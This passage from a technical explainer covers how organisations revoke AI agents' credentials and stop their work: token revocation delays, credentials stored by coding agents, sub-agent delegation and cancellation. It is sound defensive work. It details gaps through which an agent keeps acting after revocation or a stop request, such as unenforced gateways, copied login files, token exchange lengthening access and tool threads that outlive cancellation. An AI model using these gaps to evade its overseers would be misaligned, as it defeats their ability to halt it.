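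Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. In ERNW's tests, the delays were mostly shorter. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds, Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Graph varied from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW ran each combination only three times, so the results show typical delays but can't rule out rare long ones. Services enforced restrictions on network location instantly in every run, because a service can check the caller's address without waiting for a message.

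### Applications and agent identities

Software that signs in as itself has separate rules. In Entra ID, an application's entry in an organisation is called a service principal. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* covers service principals for applications that an organisation runs for its own business, and only when they call Microsoft Graph. It doesn't cover managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft looks after. Entra ID signals Microsoft Graph to reject the token when an administrator disables or deletes the service principal, or when Microsoft's risk detection rates it as high risk. Tokens under this scheme last 24 hours.

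An administrator can also mark a service principal as compromised with a single command. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) reports that Entra ID then revokes the service principal's access and users have to sign in to the application again. If Ana's agent is an ordinary application, this might be better than revoking all her sessions because it would not affect her other applications, though it would interrupt everyone else who uses the agent. Microsoft's own page concerns access that belongs to the application, so an administrator should test whether the command also stops tokens issued on a person's behalf.

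Microsoft's documentation doesn't make clear whether continuous access evaluation covers agent identities. The page on workload identities doesn't mention them. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* mentions continuous access evaluation once, as an occasion when a client requests a new token and Entra ID rechecks its policies, but doesn't name any events, services or token lifetimes for agents. Entra ID records agent identities' sign-ins in the same log as those of service principals, which suggests that the same events might apply, but this is a guess.

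The answer also depends on whose token the agent is using. When an agent acts for Ana, she is the subject of the token, so events about her should reach any service that supports the scheme, provided the agent's software requested the right kind of token. The documentation doesn't guarantee the same for an agent that acts as itself. Location rules, the fastest part of the scheme, help little in either case. Microsoft lists location conditions among the controls that don't apply to agent identities, and when an agent acts for a person, the policy is based on where the person signs in, not where the agent runs.

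Until Microsoft documents coverage, it is safer to assume that disabling an agent identity only prevents new tokens from being issued. An organisation can check this by looking for the marker and the expiry time in a test agent's access token, disabling the agent, and repeating a harmless call every ten seconds until the service refuses it.

### Long tokens with signals or short tokens without

Graslie argues in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that a 28-hour token that services can reject at any time is safer than a one-hour token that they can reject only at renewal. Microsoft similarly claims that longer lifetimes make applications more stable "without affecting security posture". Whether they are right depends on how often the signal to reject a token fails.

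Let *p* be the proportion of revocations in which the signal never takes effect. Suppose that every successful signal takes the full 15 minutes and that the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life. When the signal fails, the agent keeps its access for half of the 28 hours on average, which is 840 minutes. The mean exposure window in minutes is therefore

*W*(long) = 15(1 − *p*) + 840*p* = 15 + 825*p*

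A 60-minute token without signals has a mean window of 30 minutes. The two are equal when

15 + 825*p* = 30, so *p* = 15 ÷ 825 ≈ 1.8%

If more than about one signal in 55 fails, the short token has the smaller mean window.

The calculation assumes that the administrator revokes the refresh token immediately in both cases, that a signal either works or fails completely, and that failures do not depend on the token's age. It also assumes that, as Microsoft says, long tokens go only to clients and services that support the scheme. A service outside the scheme therefore counts as a short-token case, not a failed signal. If such a service could receive long tokens, long tokens would compare far worse with short ones. The formula leaves out the few tokens that would have expired within the 15 minutes anyway, which changes the result by about 0.01 percentage points.

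The table repeats the calculation for other delays and for Microsoft's actual default lifetimes, which give a mean window of 38 minutes.

| Signal delay | Break-even failure rate against 60-minute tokens | Break-even failure rate against tokens of 60 to 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 minutes | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| None | 3.6% | 4.5% |

Even with instant delivery, the tolerable failure rate is only a few per cent, so for 28-hour tokens reliability matters more than reducing the delay by minutes. Neither Microsoft's documentation nor ERNW's tests give a failure rate. To be 95% confident that its own rate is below 1.8%, an organisation would need about 164 successful tests in a row.

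The two approaches also carry very different risks even when they leave access open for the same average time. At that break-even point, more than 98% of revocations sent by signal take effect within 15 minutes, but the rest leave access open for 14 hours on average. With 60-minute tokens, no window exceeds an hour, but three-quarters last longer than 15 minutes. An agent that deletes files can do most of its damage in the first half-hour, so signals would usually limit it better. For an agent that slowly copies a large archive, the rare 14-hour window may be the greater worry, because it allows about 200,000 calls at four calls a second.

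Some failures are also predictable. If the administrator deletes only the agent's grant and that sends no signal, the failure rate for that revocation is 100%. A long-lived token would then keep working for 14 hours on average, and a short-lived one for half an hour.

Graslie's comparison leaves out the combination of short tokens and signals. With 60-minute tokens, a 15-minute delay and the same 1.8% failure rate, the mean window is about 13 minutes and the maximum is 60. This is safer than either arrangement in the comparison, although clients have to renew their tokens more often. ERNW found that administrators can get this combination through a Conditional Access setting for how often users must sign in. Choosing any interval returns the token lifetime to 60 to 90 minutes. In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 covered services issued long tokens, so many organisations may already have the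 combination without knowing it.

The setting suits people better than agents. Microsoft says it doesn't apply to agent identities. An administrator can apply it to Ana, which also covers an agent that acts for her, but an unattended agent would then stop whenever she had to sign in again.

### How to tell whether services have enforced a revocation

Since a failed signal can do so much harm, an administrator needs to know whether each signal has worked. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem in systems with several tool gateways, which are servers between an agent and its tools that allow or deny each call. Each gateway in the study kept its own copy of an agent's permissions, so a revocation had to reach all of them.

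Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. They use "effect" to mean a lasting change, such as a new file or database row.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Nobody else knows about it |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed event in its delivery queue | The event may not arrive |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event | The receiver may lose it |
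| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the event | The gateways may not have it |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned has installed the denial and returned a receipt | A forbidden call may already have got through |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred through any of these gateways during a set period | A later call, or a gateway missing from the list, may cause one |

They count a revocation as complete only if C0 holds and every gateway on the list has reached both C4 and C5. The stages in between show progress but don't prove that the revocation is being enforced.

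Their argument compares two cases with identical records up to C3. In one, every gateway installs the denial and refuses all further calls. In the other, the connection between the receiver and one gateway fails, and that gateway lets a call through. A monitor that has only the records up to C3 must report the same result in both cases. If it reports completion, it is wrong about the case with the failed connection. If it doesn't, it can never confirm a revocation that has worked. Reliably confirming a revocation therefore requires either evidence from the gateways and their effects, or a stronger guarantee about how the system behaves, such as the one Deochake's heartbeats provide.

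To show the gap in a running system, the researchers used Keycloak, an open-source identity server that can send CAEP events. They set up 16 cloud machines with eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. After every revocation, they sent 225 calls that would each create a file or a database row. Under normal delivery, the gateways refused all of them. They then added a firewall rule that blocked only the connection from one receiver to its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every event, so the revocation looked successful up to C3. Its gateways allowed all 112 calls sent to them, and each call created its file or row. After the researchers removed the rule and the gateways returned their receipts, no further calls got through.

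Liu and colleagues ran this sequence in 30 blocks, then repeated all 30 on a second set of machines, with the same result each time. The share of calls that got through was 49.78% (112 of 225) because the researchers had assigned that many to the affected gateways in advance. The experiment shows that calls can still take effect after a revocation is stored, but not how often this happens, since all 60 blocks were identical. The researchers acknowledge this limit and don't blame Keycloak, because they wrote the receivers and gateways themselves. In a smaller test on one machine, they used an independent product to enforce denials, with one copy guarding files and another guarding a database, and blocked updates to the file copy only. That copy allowed all 112 file calls, while the other refused all 113 database calls.

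The Keycloak experiment used a fixed list of calls, but an agent can react to a refusal, so a further test gave ten file and database tasks to a live agent based on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now dated model. After the agent's first tool call, but before it saw the result, the researchers revoked its access and waited until both receivers had verified the event. Under normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways denied them all. With the connection to the gateways blocked, it made 344 more calls across 20 runs, all of which went through, causing 145 effects.

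The difference between 31 and 344 doesn't measure how much the fault increased the agent's activity in general, because an agent often gives up after a refusal but carries on after a success. Some runs also ended before the agent had made a second call. The agent completed only 4 of 60 tasks in the whole test, so the effects came mostly from work that failed. The owner's files were still changed, and a more capable agent might have changed more of them.

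Resending the event may not repair this kind of failure. Keycloak treated the event as delivered once the receiver acknowledged it, so a later poll would not have returned it. Liu and colleagues conclude that a repair has to start from a missing gateway receipt or from a record of revocations that the gateways can read independently. In their simulation of ten revocation methods, with 20% of the signals suppressed, CAEP-style signals reached only 80% of the gateways, while direct messages combined with an independent repair route reached them all. With half the signals suppressed, the combination exceeded the researchers' preset limit on messages per gateway. The simulation used simplified models and did not test actual products.

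The researchers also built a monitor that collects gateway receipts and independent records of effects. It classifies a revocation as complete, partial, violated or impossible to judge, and a late receipt can't erase a violation. Only one of the eight test cases was a completed revocation. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly reported completion in the other seven, and a rule that stopped at C4 did so in five. The monitor made no errors, though the researchers had designed it with these cases in mind.

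Few administrators have such evidence today. Parecki's optional completion message would confirm what the issuer has done (C0). ERNW notes that customers can't observe the messages between Entra ID and Microsoft's services, so they can't collect C4 receipts from Exchange. Administrators can only try a revoked token at each service and look for effects after the revocation. Liu and colleagues suggest that, while the result is uncertain, high-impact workflows could pause new tool calls, check each call directly with the issuer or end the affected tasks.

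Even a verdict of "complete" applies only to the gateways on the administrator's list and the period she observed. Ana's sub-agent may use another provider's gateway that her employer doesn't know about, and a gateway on an offline laptop can't return a receipt.

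## Removing credentials from laptops and other devices

An administrator can block most of what Ana's agent does without touching her laptop, because the services that accept the agent's credentials run elsewhere. But the laptop holds keys and cookies that her employer's directory never issued, and anyone who copies them can use them from another machine.

People often confuse revoking a credential with deleting it from a device, or with disabling or wiping the device. Revoking a credential means cancelling it at its issuer, which makes every copy useless once the exposure window has passed. Deleting the local copy removes one file but leaves the credential valid. Disabling or wiping the device affects that machine but no copies elsewhere.

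### What agents leave on a device

*Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), a survey by the security company Netwrix, lists where 14 AI tools keep their credentials. Many save them as readable text in a file at a predictable place in the user's home directory. Others use the operating system's encrypted key store, such as Keychain on a Mac or Credential Manager on Windows. An agent running under Ana's account can often also read what other programs have stored under that account, such as browser cookies and saved logins for Amazon's and Google's cloud command-line tools.

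The settings files for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are a particular concern because a single file lists the tools an agent connects to and often includes their keys. In an example from Netwrix, one file contains credentials for GitHub, Azure DevOps, Slack and a production database. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, found in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that official setup guides for popular servers show users how to put the key in the settings file or in the command that starts the server.

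Tokens that a user approved in her browser can also end up in a readable file. *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext*, from SecretSpec, a maker of secret-storage software, describes a test of Anthropic's coding agent on Linux. The file that holds the agent's login also contained access tokens for the tool servers the tester had connected. OAuth standardises how a program obtains such tokens but doesn't provide a safe place to keep them.

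Claude Code restricts this file to the user's own account, which keeps out other people who use the computer but not other programs that Ana runs. Key stores can have a similar weakness. Silverfort, a security company, found that malicious software running under the user's account could read Claude Code's login from a Mac's Keychain without a password prompt. Anthropic maintains that this is not a vulnerability, according to Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026).

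### What logging out does

The table compares Claude Code with two other widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Authentication* and GitHub's *Command-line commands*.

| Agent | Where it stores its login | What the vendor says logout does |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Keychain on a Mac, with a readable file as a fallback; a readable file on Linux and Windows | Removes and revokes the credential after one type of sign-in; no such statement for the others |
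| Codex | A readable file or the system's key store, depending on the settings | Makes the user sign in again next time |
| Copilot CLI | The system's key store, with a readable file as a fallback | Signs the user out and removes stored credentials |

Anthropic says the logout command "removes and revokes" the credential of anyone who signs in through its Console, a website for customers who pay by usage, and chooses not to create an API key. For ordinary claude.ai accounts, Anthropic describes the command only as a way to log out and sign in again. The command may also revoke that login, but an administrator can't assume it does.

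Codex's logout command appears to delete credentials only from the device. The original version, which OpenAI added in August 2025, only deleted the stored login file, as Peal's change to *codex-rs* (2025) shows. Simplified Guide, an independent website, says the command cleans up local files and revokes nothing at the issuer. Neither source is strong evidence about the current version.

An organisation can use a test account to check whether logging out of any of these agents revokes the login. It signs in on one machine, copies the login file to a second, logs out on the first and keeps using the copy until the access token expires. If the second machine can still obtain a new token, logging out did not revoke the login.

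Logging out may not even stop the agent on the same machine. GitHub explains that Copilot CLI checks three environment variables (values a program inherits when it starts), then the key store, and finally the login of GitHub CLI, a separate program. So after a user logs out of Copilot, the next command might still succeed with GitHub CLI's login. Logging out of GitHub CLI doesn't invalidate its tokens either, according to GitHub's *gh-auth-logout* (2024).

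Claude Code likewise uses an API key in an environment variable instead of the user's saved login, and in non-interactive mode it does so without prompting the user. Anthropic also offers a command that creates a one-year token for scripts. The command displays the token but doesn't save it, so an administrator has no standard place to look for copies. If Ana created one the day before she lost her laptop, it could work for another 364 days unless somebody cancelled it. The token permits only requests to the model, but an agent authenticated with it can still use tool servers configured on its machine.

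Users may also struggle to find out which logins exist. In *Add OAuth session management for OpenAI developer tools*, a request on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that Codex offers no way to list active logins or revoke just one. The user gives the hypothetical example of a developer who has signed in on many machines, including a laptop, a container and several rented servers. If an attacker takes over one server, she can't tell whether changing her password has cut off that server's access. OpenAI has not confirmed the user's account. It does let members of business workspaces create separate Codex tokens that they can revoke. OpenAI's *Access tokens* specifies that a revoked token can't start new runs, but this doesn't establish what happens to a run already under way.

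### A lost laptop and an offline laptop

Suppose, in the first case, that Ana leaves her laptop on a train at 14:00 and a stranger later connects it to the internet. In the second case, the laptop is in a holiday house with no internet connection, and her agent is still running on it.

| Action | Lost laptop | Offline laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the local copies | Nobody can reach the files | Works only if someone goes to the house |
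| Cancel credentials at their issuers | Works for every copy, including any the stranger made | Works before the laptop reconnects, except for keys checked only on the laptop |
| Disable the device in the cloud directory | Blocks the device's own sign-ins to the directory, but not keys from other providers | Takes effect when the laptop next contacts the directory |
| Wipe the device | Erases the laptop once it connects, but no copies made earlier | Waits until the laptop connects |

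Cancelling credentials helps most with the lost laptop. The administrator revokes Ana's refresh tokens in the directory, has somebody end her session in the expense application, and asks the project-tracking company to delete the key. Microsoft treats disabling a user, revoking her refresh tokens and disabling her devices as separate steps, so the administrator can do the last two without disabling Ana's account, and she can keep working on another computer.

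A remote wipe is useful for removing the files themselves. Microsoft says it can reset a device that the organisation manages to factory settings, but on an unmanaged device it can remove company data only from managed applications. In both cases the wipe can't start until the device is online, so a stranger who keeps the laptop offline can take as long as he likes to try to get past its password and disk encryption.

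Wiping also destroys information the administrator may need. The tool configuration file might be the only list of the API keys on the laptop, and Microsoft warns that nobody can recover data after a wipe. She should cancel the credentials she knows about immediately and look for the others in a recent backup. She has to weigh the benefit of completing the list before wiping against the extra time this would give the stranger.

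The offline laptop is less urgent at first because its agent can't reach Ana's mail or the expense application. The administrator can use that time to cancel all the agent's credentials. When the laptop reconnects at 18:00, it may receive the wipe command within seconds of the agent's first calls, but the order won't matter if the services already refuse those credentials.

An agent whose model runs on the laptop can do some of its work offline, such as reading downloaded mail and changing local files. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can survive the loss of access to its source. The agent may also hold a key that only the laptop checks, such as the password to an encrypted local database or a key that a local tool server compares with a value in its settings. To revoke such a key, somebody has to change the database or the settings. Nobody can do this remotely while the laptop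 is offline, and adding the key to a revocation list elsewhere has no effect.

An expiry date would help only if the laptop's clock were correct, and the user can set it back. A local tool server could instead require fresh heartbeats, as in Deochake's scheme, but it would then reject all calls soon after the connection failed, including those Ana still wanted. Someone with full control of the laptop could also alter the program that does the checking.

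### Copies in backups, synced folders and containers

Deleting a credential works only if the administrator finds every copy. GitGuardian counted the copies on machines affected by Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which malicious software packages collected secrets from the machines that installed them. In data from 6,943 machines, it found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build outputs and tool caches.

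That figure may not apply to an ordinary laptop, because all the machines had installed software development packages and 59% were automated build servers. GitGuardian argues that its counts are too low, because the malware didn't search the folders where agents keep their memory.

Other copies of a key are stored outside the laptop. If Ana deletes a settings file containing a key on Tuesday and then restores her laptop from Monday's backup, the key comes back. Netwrix reports that if a user turns on settings synchronisation in the code editor VS Code, it can upload the tool settings of Cline, another coding agent, to the cloud. If a developer saves a key in a project's version history and later deletes it from the current files, anyone with the history can still retrieve it.

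Deleting a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, may also leave a login behind. Developers often discard and rebuild containers, and Anthropic describes how to keep a Claude Code login in a separate storage volume so that the user needn't sign in again after a rebuild. OpenAI gives instructions for copying a Codex login file from a laptop to a remote server or into a container. Its guide for build machines also explains how to preserve the file after each token renewal, and limits each copy to one machine or one sequence of jobs. If Ana has copied her login file to a server, wiping her laptop leaves a working login there.

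Old copies of refresh tokens are less dangerous if the issuer replaces the token at each renewal, as Netwrix says Anthropic does, because the token in last month's backup will probably be out of date. But a thief who copies the current token and uses it first receives the replacement, and Ana's own copy may stop working. An API key doesn't change when somebody uses it, so an old copy works as well as a current one.

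Hiding a credential doesn't cancel it. GitGuardian scanned container registries (servers that distribute the files from which containers start) whose owners had left them open to the internet. About 18% of the registries became inaccessible within weeks, but in several cases the credentials GitGuardian had found there still worked.

### How long leaked keys keep working

In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub. It confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked when it found them. The true share could be higher, since GitGuardian has no automatic test for many kinds of key. Of the working secrets, 14%, or roughly 300, were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which can include a username and password.

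These numbers count keys that people published by mistake. They show that such files often contain real keys, but they don't measure what proportion of laptops hold one. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the problem. It counted the keys with its own detection software, and its report ends with an offer of a free trial.

The figures on how long keys last are more useful for revocation. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in earlier years:

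| Year in which the secret was valid | Still valid in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

A heading in the report gives the first figure as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022, but the test covered only secrets that worked at the time. Many other leaked strings were probably never usable or had already expired.

Owners seem to cancel a leaked key early or not at all. About 23% of the 2025 secrets had stopped working within roughly a year. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the share of 2022 secrets that still worked fell only from nearly 70% to just over 64%, so about one in twelve of the surviving keys stopped working in its fourth year. GitGuardian says owners are afraid of breaking something, because build systems, containers and other teams may all depend on the same key. A key is harder to cancel safely when it has been copied to more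 places.

### Tokens tied to one device

One remedy makes copied tokens useless on other machines. A security chip in the laptop creates a pair of keys and never releases the private one. When Ana signs in, the cloud directory links her refresh token to the public key. To renew her access token, her software has to send the refresh token with a new signature from the chip, and the directory checks both. A thief who has only the token file can't produce the signature.

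Microsoft's Token Protection makes Entra ID require device-bound tokens. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, it is meant to stop attackers from using stolen refresh tokens to request access tokens. If the scheme binds only the refresh token, a copied access token still works on other devices until it expires.

Binding does not stop an agent that is still running on Ana's laptop, malicious software on the laptop, or a thief who gets past the login screen, because the chip still signs for all of them. An administrator therefore still has to revoke the token at the directory. Binding also does not protect the project-tracking key, which the provider accepts from any machine.

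The method also conflicts with how people use agents on servers. OpenAI's instructions suggest copying a Codex login to a remote machine, but a login that depended on a laptop's chip would not work there. Each machine would need its own login, which is less convenient but could let an administrator cancel one machine's access without affecting the rest.

A weaker form of binding needs no special chip. Grafana Labs' *Keychain credential storage*, which covers an older release of a command-line tool, describes a settings file that contains only a reference to a credential in the system's key store. The reference is tied to the file's location and the credential's destination, so a copy of the file in a backup or synced folder doesn't give access to the credential. But a program that extracts the credential from the key store can copy it anywhere.

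### A broker that holds the keys

The other remedy is to keep service keys off the laptop. Suppose Ana's agent needs a list of open tasks from the project-tracking tool. It sends the request to a credential broker, which stores the key. The broker checks that the agent still has permission, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. Because the agent never receives the key, the administrator can revoke the agent's access at the broker without replacing the key for everyone else.

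*How to revoke AI agent access in one place* (Dodds, 2026), a post on the vendor's own blog, describes one such product, Kody. An account owner can see a list of connected agents and revoke any of them while the others keep working. The owner can also delete or replace a stored key, which affects every agent that relies on it. Dodds says that revoking a token that scripts use to reach Kody takes effect on the next request.

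Dodds acknowledges that this depends on deleting the old copies of a key after moving it into the broker. Because deletion is so unreliable, it is safer to have the provider issue a new key for the broker and cancel the old one, which also disables any copies that were missed.

The laptop still needs a credential to reach the broker. A thief who copies that credential can make any call the broker allows until somebody revokes it, although binding it to the laptop's chip would prevent its use elsewhere. An agent that works through Ana's browser session bypasses the broker. Anthropic's gateway for companies has a narrower role than the broker. A Claude Code session needs only a gateway token to reach the model, but the gateway doesn't revoke the keys in the user's tool settings.

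A broker is also a valuable target. GitGuardian's researchers found that a flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers, exposed a token with excessive permissions. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. If a broker fails, every agent that depends on it stops. An organisation that uses a broker therefore replaces many small risks with one larger one, but it can monitor and revoke access centrally.

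Hiding the key also doesn't stop an authorised agent from misusing it. If Ana's agent may delete tasks, an ordinary broker will forward a request to delete all of them. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, SUDP, in which the user approves a precise description of one operation, and the party that holds the credentials carries out an operation only if it matches that description. This limits what a misbehaving agent can do before anyone revokes its access, but the user has to understand each operation she approves. Once the broker has completed a call, revoking the agent's access can't retrieve data the agent received or undo changes the call made.

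## Stopping sub-agents and work already started

By 14:00, Ana's agent has passed part of its access to a sub-agent at another provider and left a job with a cloud scheduler. An administrator who cancels every credential the agent itself holds may still find at 18:00 that the sub-agent or the scheduled job has acted in Ana's name.

Ana's agent is P and the sub-agent is X. P has also given work to W, an agent that summarises documents for the whole department. Ana's colleague Ben has his own agent, Q, which also uses W.

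### How an agent passes its access on

P could send X a copy of its own token, but X would then have all of P's access and services couldn't tell the two apart. Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, avoids this. P sends its access token to the authorisation server and requests a new token for X. The new token can have fewer scopes, name a different service and carry an actor claim that identifies X.

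Under the extension, the exchange is a one-off event that doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the authorisation server later revokes P's token, X's token stays valid unless the server has recorded the connection and acts on it. X may also have a token from another company's authorisation server, which might never receive notice of the revocation.

An exchange can even lengthen the exposure window. P's token from 13:40 expires at 14:55. Suppose the other company's server checks only the signature and expiry time of the tokens it receives, and issues tokens that last an hour. At 14:54, P can exchange its revoked token for one that lets X work until 15:54. If X passes its access on in the same way at 15:53, the next agent can work until 16:53. The two exchanges lengthen the window from 55 minutes to almost three hours. A server can prevent this by never issuing a token that expires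 later than the one it received.

With some tokens, the holder can make a narrower version without contacting anybody. The best-known kind is the macaroon, which Google researchers introduced in 2014. The issuer computes a signature from a secret key *K* and an identifier, using HMAC, a function whose output nobody can reproduce without the key. To add a restriction, P uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

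*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only the Reports folder")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "only until 14:10")

P sends X the identifier, the two restrictions, and *s*₂. X can add further restrictions but can't remove one, because that requires *s*₁ or *s*₀, which X can't compute from *s*₂. A service that knows *K* repeats the calculation and compares the result with the value X sends.

The issuer took no part in this, so it has no record that X's token exists. Whether revoking P's token also stops X depends on what the service's list of revoked tokens contains. If it contains the identifier, the service refuses P's token and every token derived from it, because they all share that identifier. If it contains only the final signature of P's token, X's token still works because its signature is different. Revoking the identifier also can't cut off X alone, because P would lose access too.

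Biscuits, a newer kind of token, use public-key signatures, so a service can check them with only the issuer's public key. Each holder who narrows a Biscuit adds a signed block with its own revocation identifier, and tokens derived later keep all the earlier blocks. An administrator can therefore revoke X and its descendants by putting the identifier of P's block for X on a revocation list. Listing the first block's identifier revokes the original token and all its descendants. Revocation works only if the services receive the list and check it.

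This kind of narrowing guarantees that a sub-agent can't gain more access than its parent had. Somebody still has to choose the right limits, and Zhou and Zhang note that in some designs this choice depends on a model. For revocation, the most useful limit is an expiry time. If P gives X ten-minute tokens and replaces them while the work continues, X loses its access within ten minutes after P is stopped, even if the administrator doesn't know X exists.

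### Revoking an agent and everything below it

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a single request that can revoke an agent and its sub-agents. The administrator sends the authorisation server the agent's identifier, a reason and a "cascade depth". A depth of 0 revokes only the named agent, and −1 revokes all its descendants as well. The request can also remove selected scopes or suspend the agent for a set number of seconds, which would suit an administrator who wants to investigate before making a final decision.

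In the draft's example, an administrator revokes an agent for unusual behaviour and sets no depth limit. The server returns "completed" and lists the agent, three sub-agents, 15 revoked tokens, 15 sent events and no failures. This is far more informative than OAuth's existing revocation reply.

However, the server can report only on agents and tokens it knows about. The draft doesn't explain how the server learns which agents descend from which, and it doesn't define the events that the server sends. The count would omit a macaroon that P narrowed offline or a token that another company issued to X. "Completed" therefore describes the issuer's own records, which is only stage C0 on the earlier C0–C5 scale.

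The request also has no field for a user, and Parecki's proposal has no field for an agent. If W serves both Ana and Ben, neither request can withdraw W's access to Ana's files while leaving its access to Ben's in place.

The proposal is at an early stage. Chen and Su of China Mobile submitted it to the IETF as individuals on 27 April 2026, and it has no formal standing there. This version expires on 29 October 2026. Its security section contains only "TBD", a serious omission for a request that could shut down all of a company's agents at once. The draft also gives two different error codes for an unknown agent, one in its table and another in its example.

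### Which agents should lose access

If the administrator revokes P with unlimited depth, W is revoked too, and Ben's agent loses a helper that Ben was entitled to use. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) offers a more exact rule. Its system, Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, revokes a link between two parties, such as Ana's delegation to P, and then works out which agents have lost all their authority.

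Let *G* be the delegation graph, in which each arrow leads from a person or agent to an agent that received access. Let reach(*G*) be all the agents one can get to by following arrows from a person who can grant access, and let *R* be the set of revoked links. The agents that lose their authority are

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *R*)

In the example, Ana authorises P, and P authorises W and X. Ben authorises Q, and Q authorises W. Before the revocation, reach(*G*) contains P, Q, W and X. Once the administrator removes the link from Ana to P, no arrow leads from Ana to any agent, and the arrows from Ben lead only to Q and W. Subtracting them from the original four leaves P and X, which lose their authority. W keeps working for Ben.

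The table compares this with simpler methods, on the assumption that X runs at another company.

| Method | Agents revoked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke P alone | P | X keeps its access |
| Revoke P and all its descendants | P, W, X | Ben loses W |
| Revoke P and those descendants that Ana's employer can see | P, W | Ben loses W, and X keeps its access |
| Apply VERA's rule | P, X | W continues for Ben |

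When an administrator revokes several links at once, the program has to remove all of them before it checks who is still reachable, or update the graph after each removal. Suppose she removes the links from P to W and from Q to W, which are W's only sources of authority. If the program checks each removal separately against the original graph, the other link still connects W each time, so the program wrongly leaves W's access in place.

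Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule on workflows in LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. Agents with more than one parent appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations, and in eight the sharing crossed organisational boundaries. In 320 cases, revoking all descendants would have removed a shared agent that still had a valid path, and VERA kept the agent every time. The rule is defined to keep such agents, so the tests mainly confirm that the software applies it correctly. The 25 combinations are too few to show how often companies share agents in practice.

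VERA also lets a service check which agents have lost their authority without contacting a central server, because each delegation and revocation carries a signature that the service can verify. The check is accurate only for the revocations that the service has received. Liu, Yu and Jiang leave the delivery of those messages to other systems, so VERA depends on those systems for a revocation to take effect.

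The rule also assumes that any one valid path is enough to authorise an agent. That works for a shared summariser that either Ana or Ben may use, but not for an agent that releases payments only when both approve. If Ana withdraws, the payment agent should stop, but the rule would keep it running because Ben's path remains. Organisations that require joint approval need a different formula.

Even where one path is enough to keep W running, W may not be entitled to all the access it had. It may still hold a token for Ana's files, and Ben's delegation gives it no right to them. An organisation could apply the rule separately to each permission. In a graph that covers only access to Ana's files, no path leads from Ben to W, so W loses that permission, as do P and X. W then has to discard its tokens for Ana's files and drop any task that depended on them.

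Offline agents also complicate revocation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an administrator might revoke an agent while one of its descendants is disconnected, and a later descendant might then present a cached permission that still looks valid. The paper proposes that services check an agent's whole line of descent against current revocations every time it attempts a consequential action. The service doesn't need to know about the later descendant in advance, but it must be able to reach up-to-date records.

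### Why Ana's 18:00 job still runs

Suppose the job P left with the scheduler uses the API key to close finished tasks in the project-tracking tool. At 14:00 the administrator asks the provider that runs P to cancel P's task, stops P's process on the laptop and revokes P's tokens. All three steps succeed, but none of them stops the job.

| What the administrator sees | What it establishes | Why the job can still run |
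|---|---|---|
| The provider confirms the cancellation | The provider has accepted the request | P created the job earlier, and the scheduler stores it separately |
| P's process has ended | One program on one machine has stopped | The scheduler runs in a cloud service |
| The directory has revoked P's tokens | P can't get new tokens from the directory | The job uses a key that the directory didn't issue |

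If the job read Ana's mail instead, revoking the tokens would probably stop it. But it could still run if the scheduler had obtained its own token, or if the service checked P's permission only when it accepted the job and not again at 18:00.

Cancelling a task gives weak assurance that the work will stop, because agent protocols treat cancellation as a request. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol through which agents give each other tasks. Under MCP, a cancelled task may take some time to reach its final state. Under A2A, the receiving agent attempts to cancel the task but doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has ended. Both choices are reasonable, since a remote agent may already have sent a payment when the request arrives. An administrator who receives a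 confirmation therefore can't conclude that nothing more will happen.

Stop controls can fail in the same way inside a single program. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Each test used a small program that performed one recorded action, and checked whether that action happened after a stop. The tests used no language model, so the results reflect the frameworks themselves.

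In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread, a part of the program that continues on its own, could still act after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The framework stopped waiting for the thread but didn't stop it. Interruptible tools did stop properly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried them. In the sixth framework, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even interruptible tools completed their actions after cancellation.

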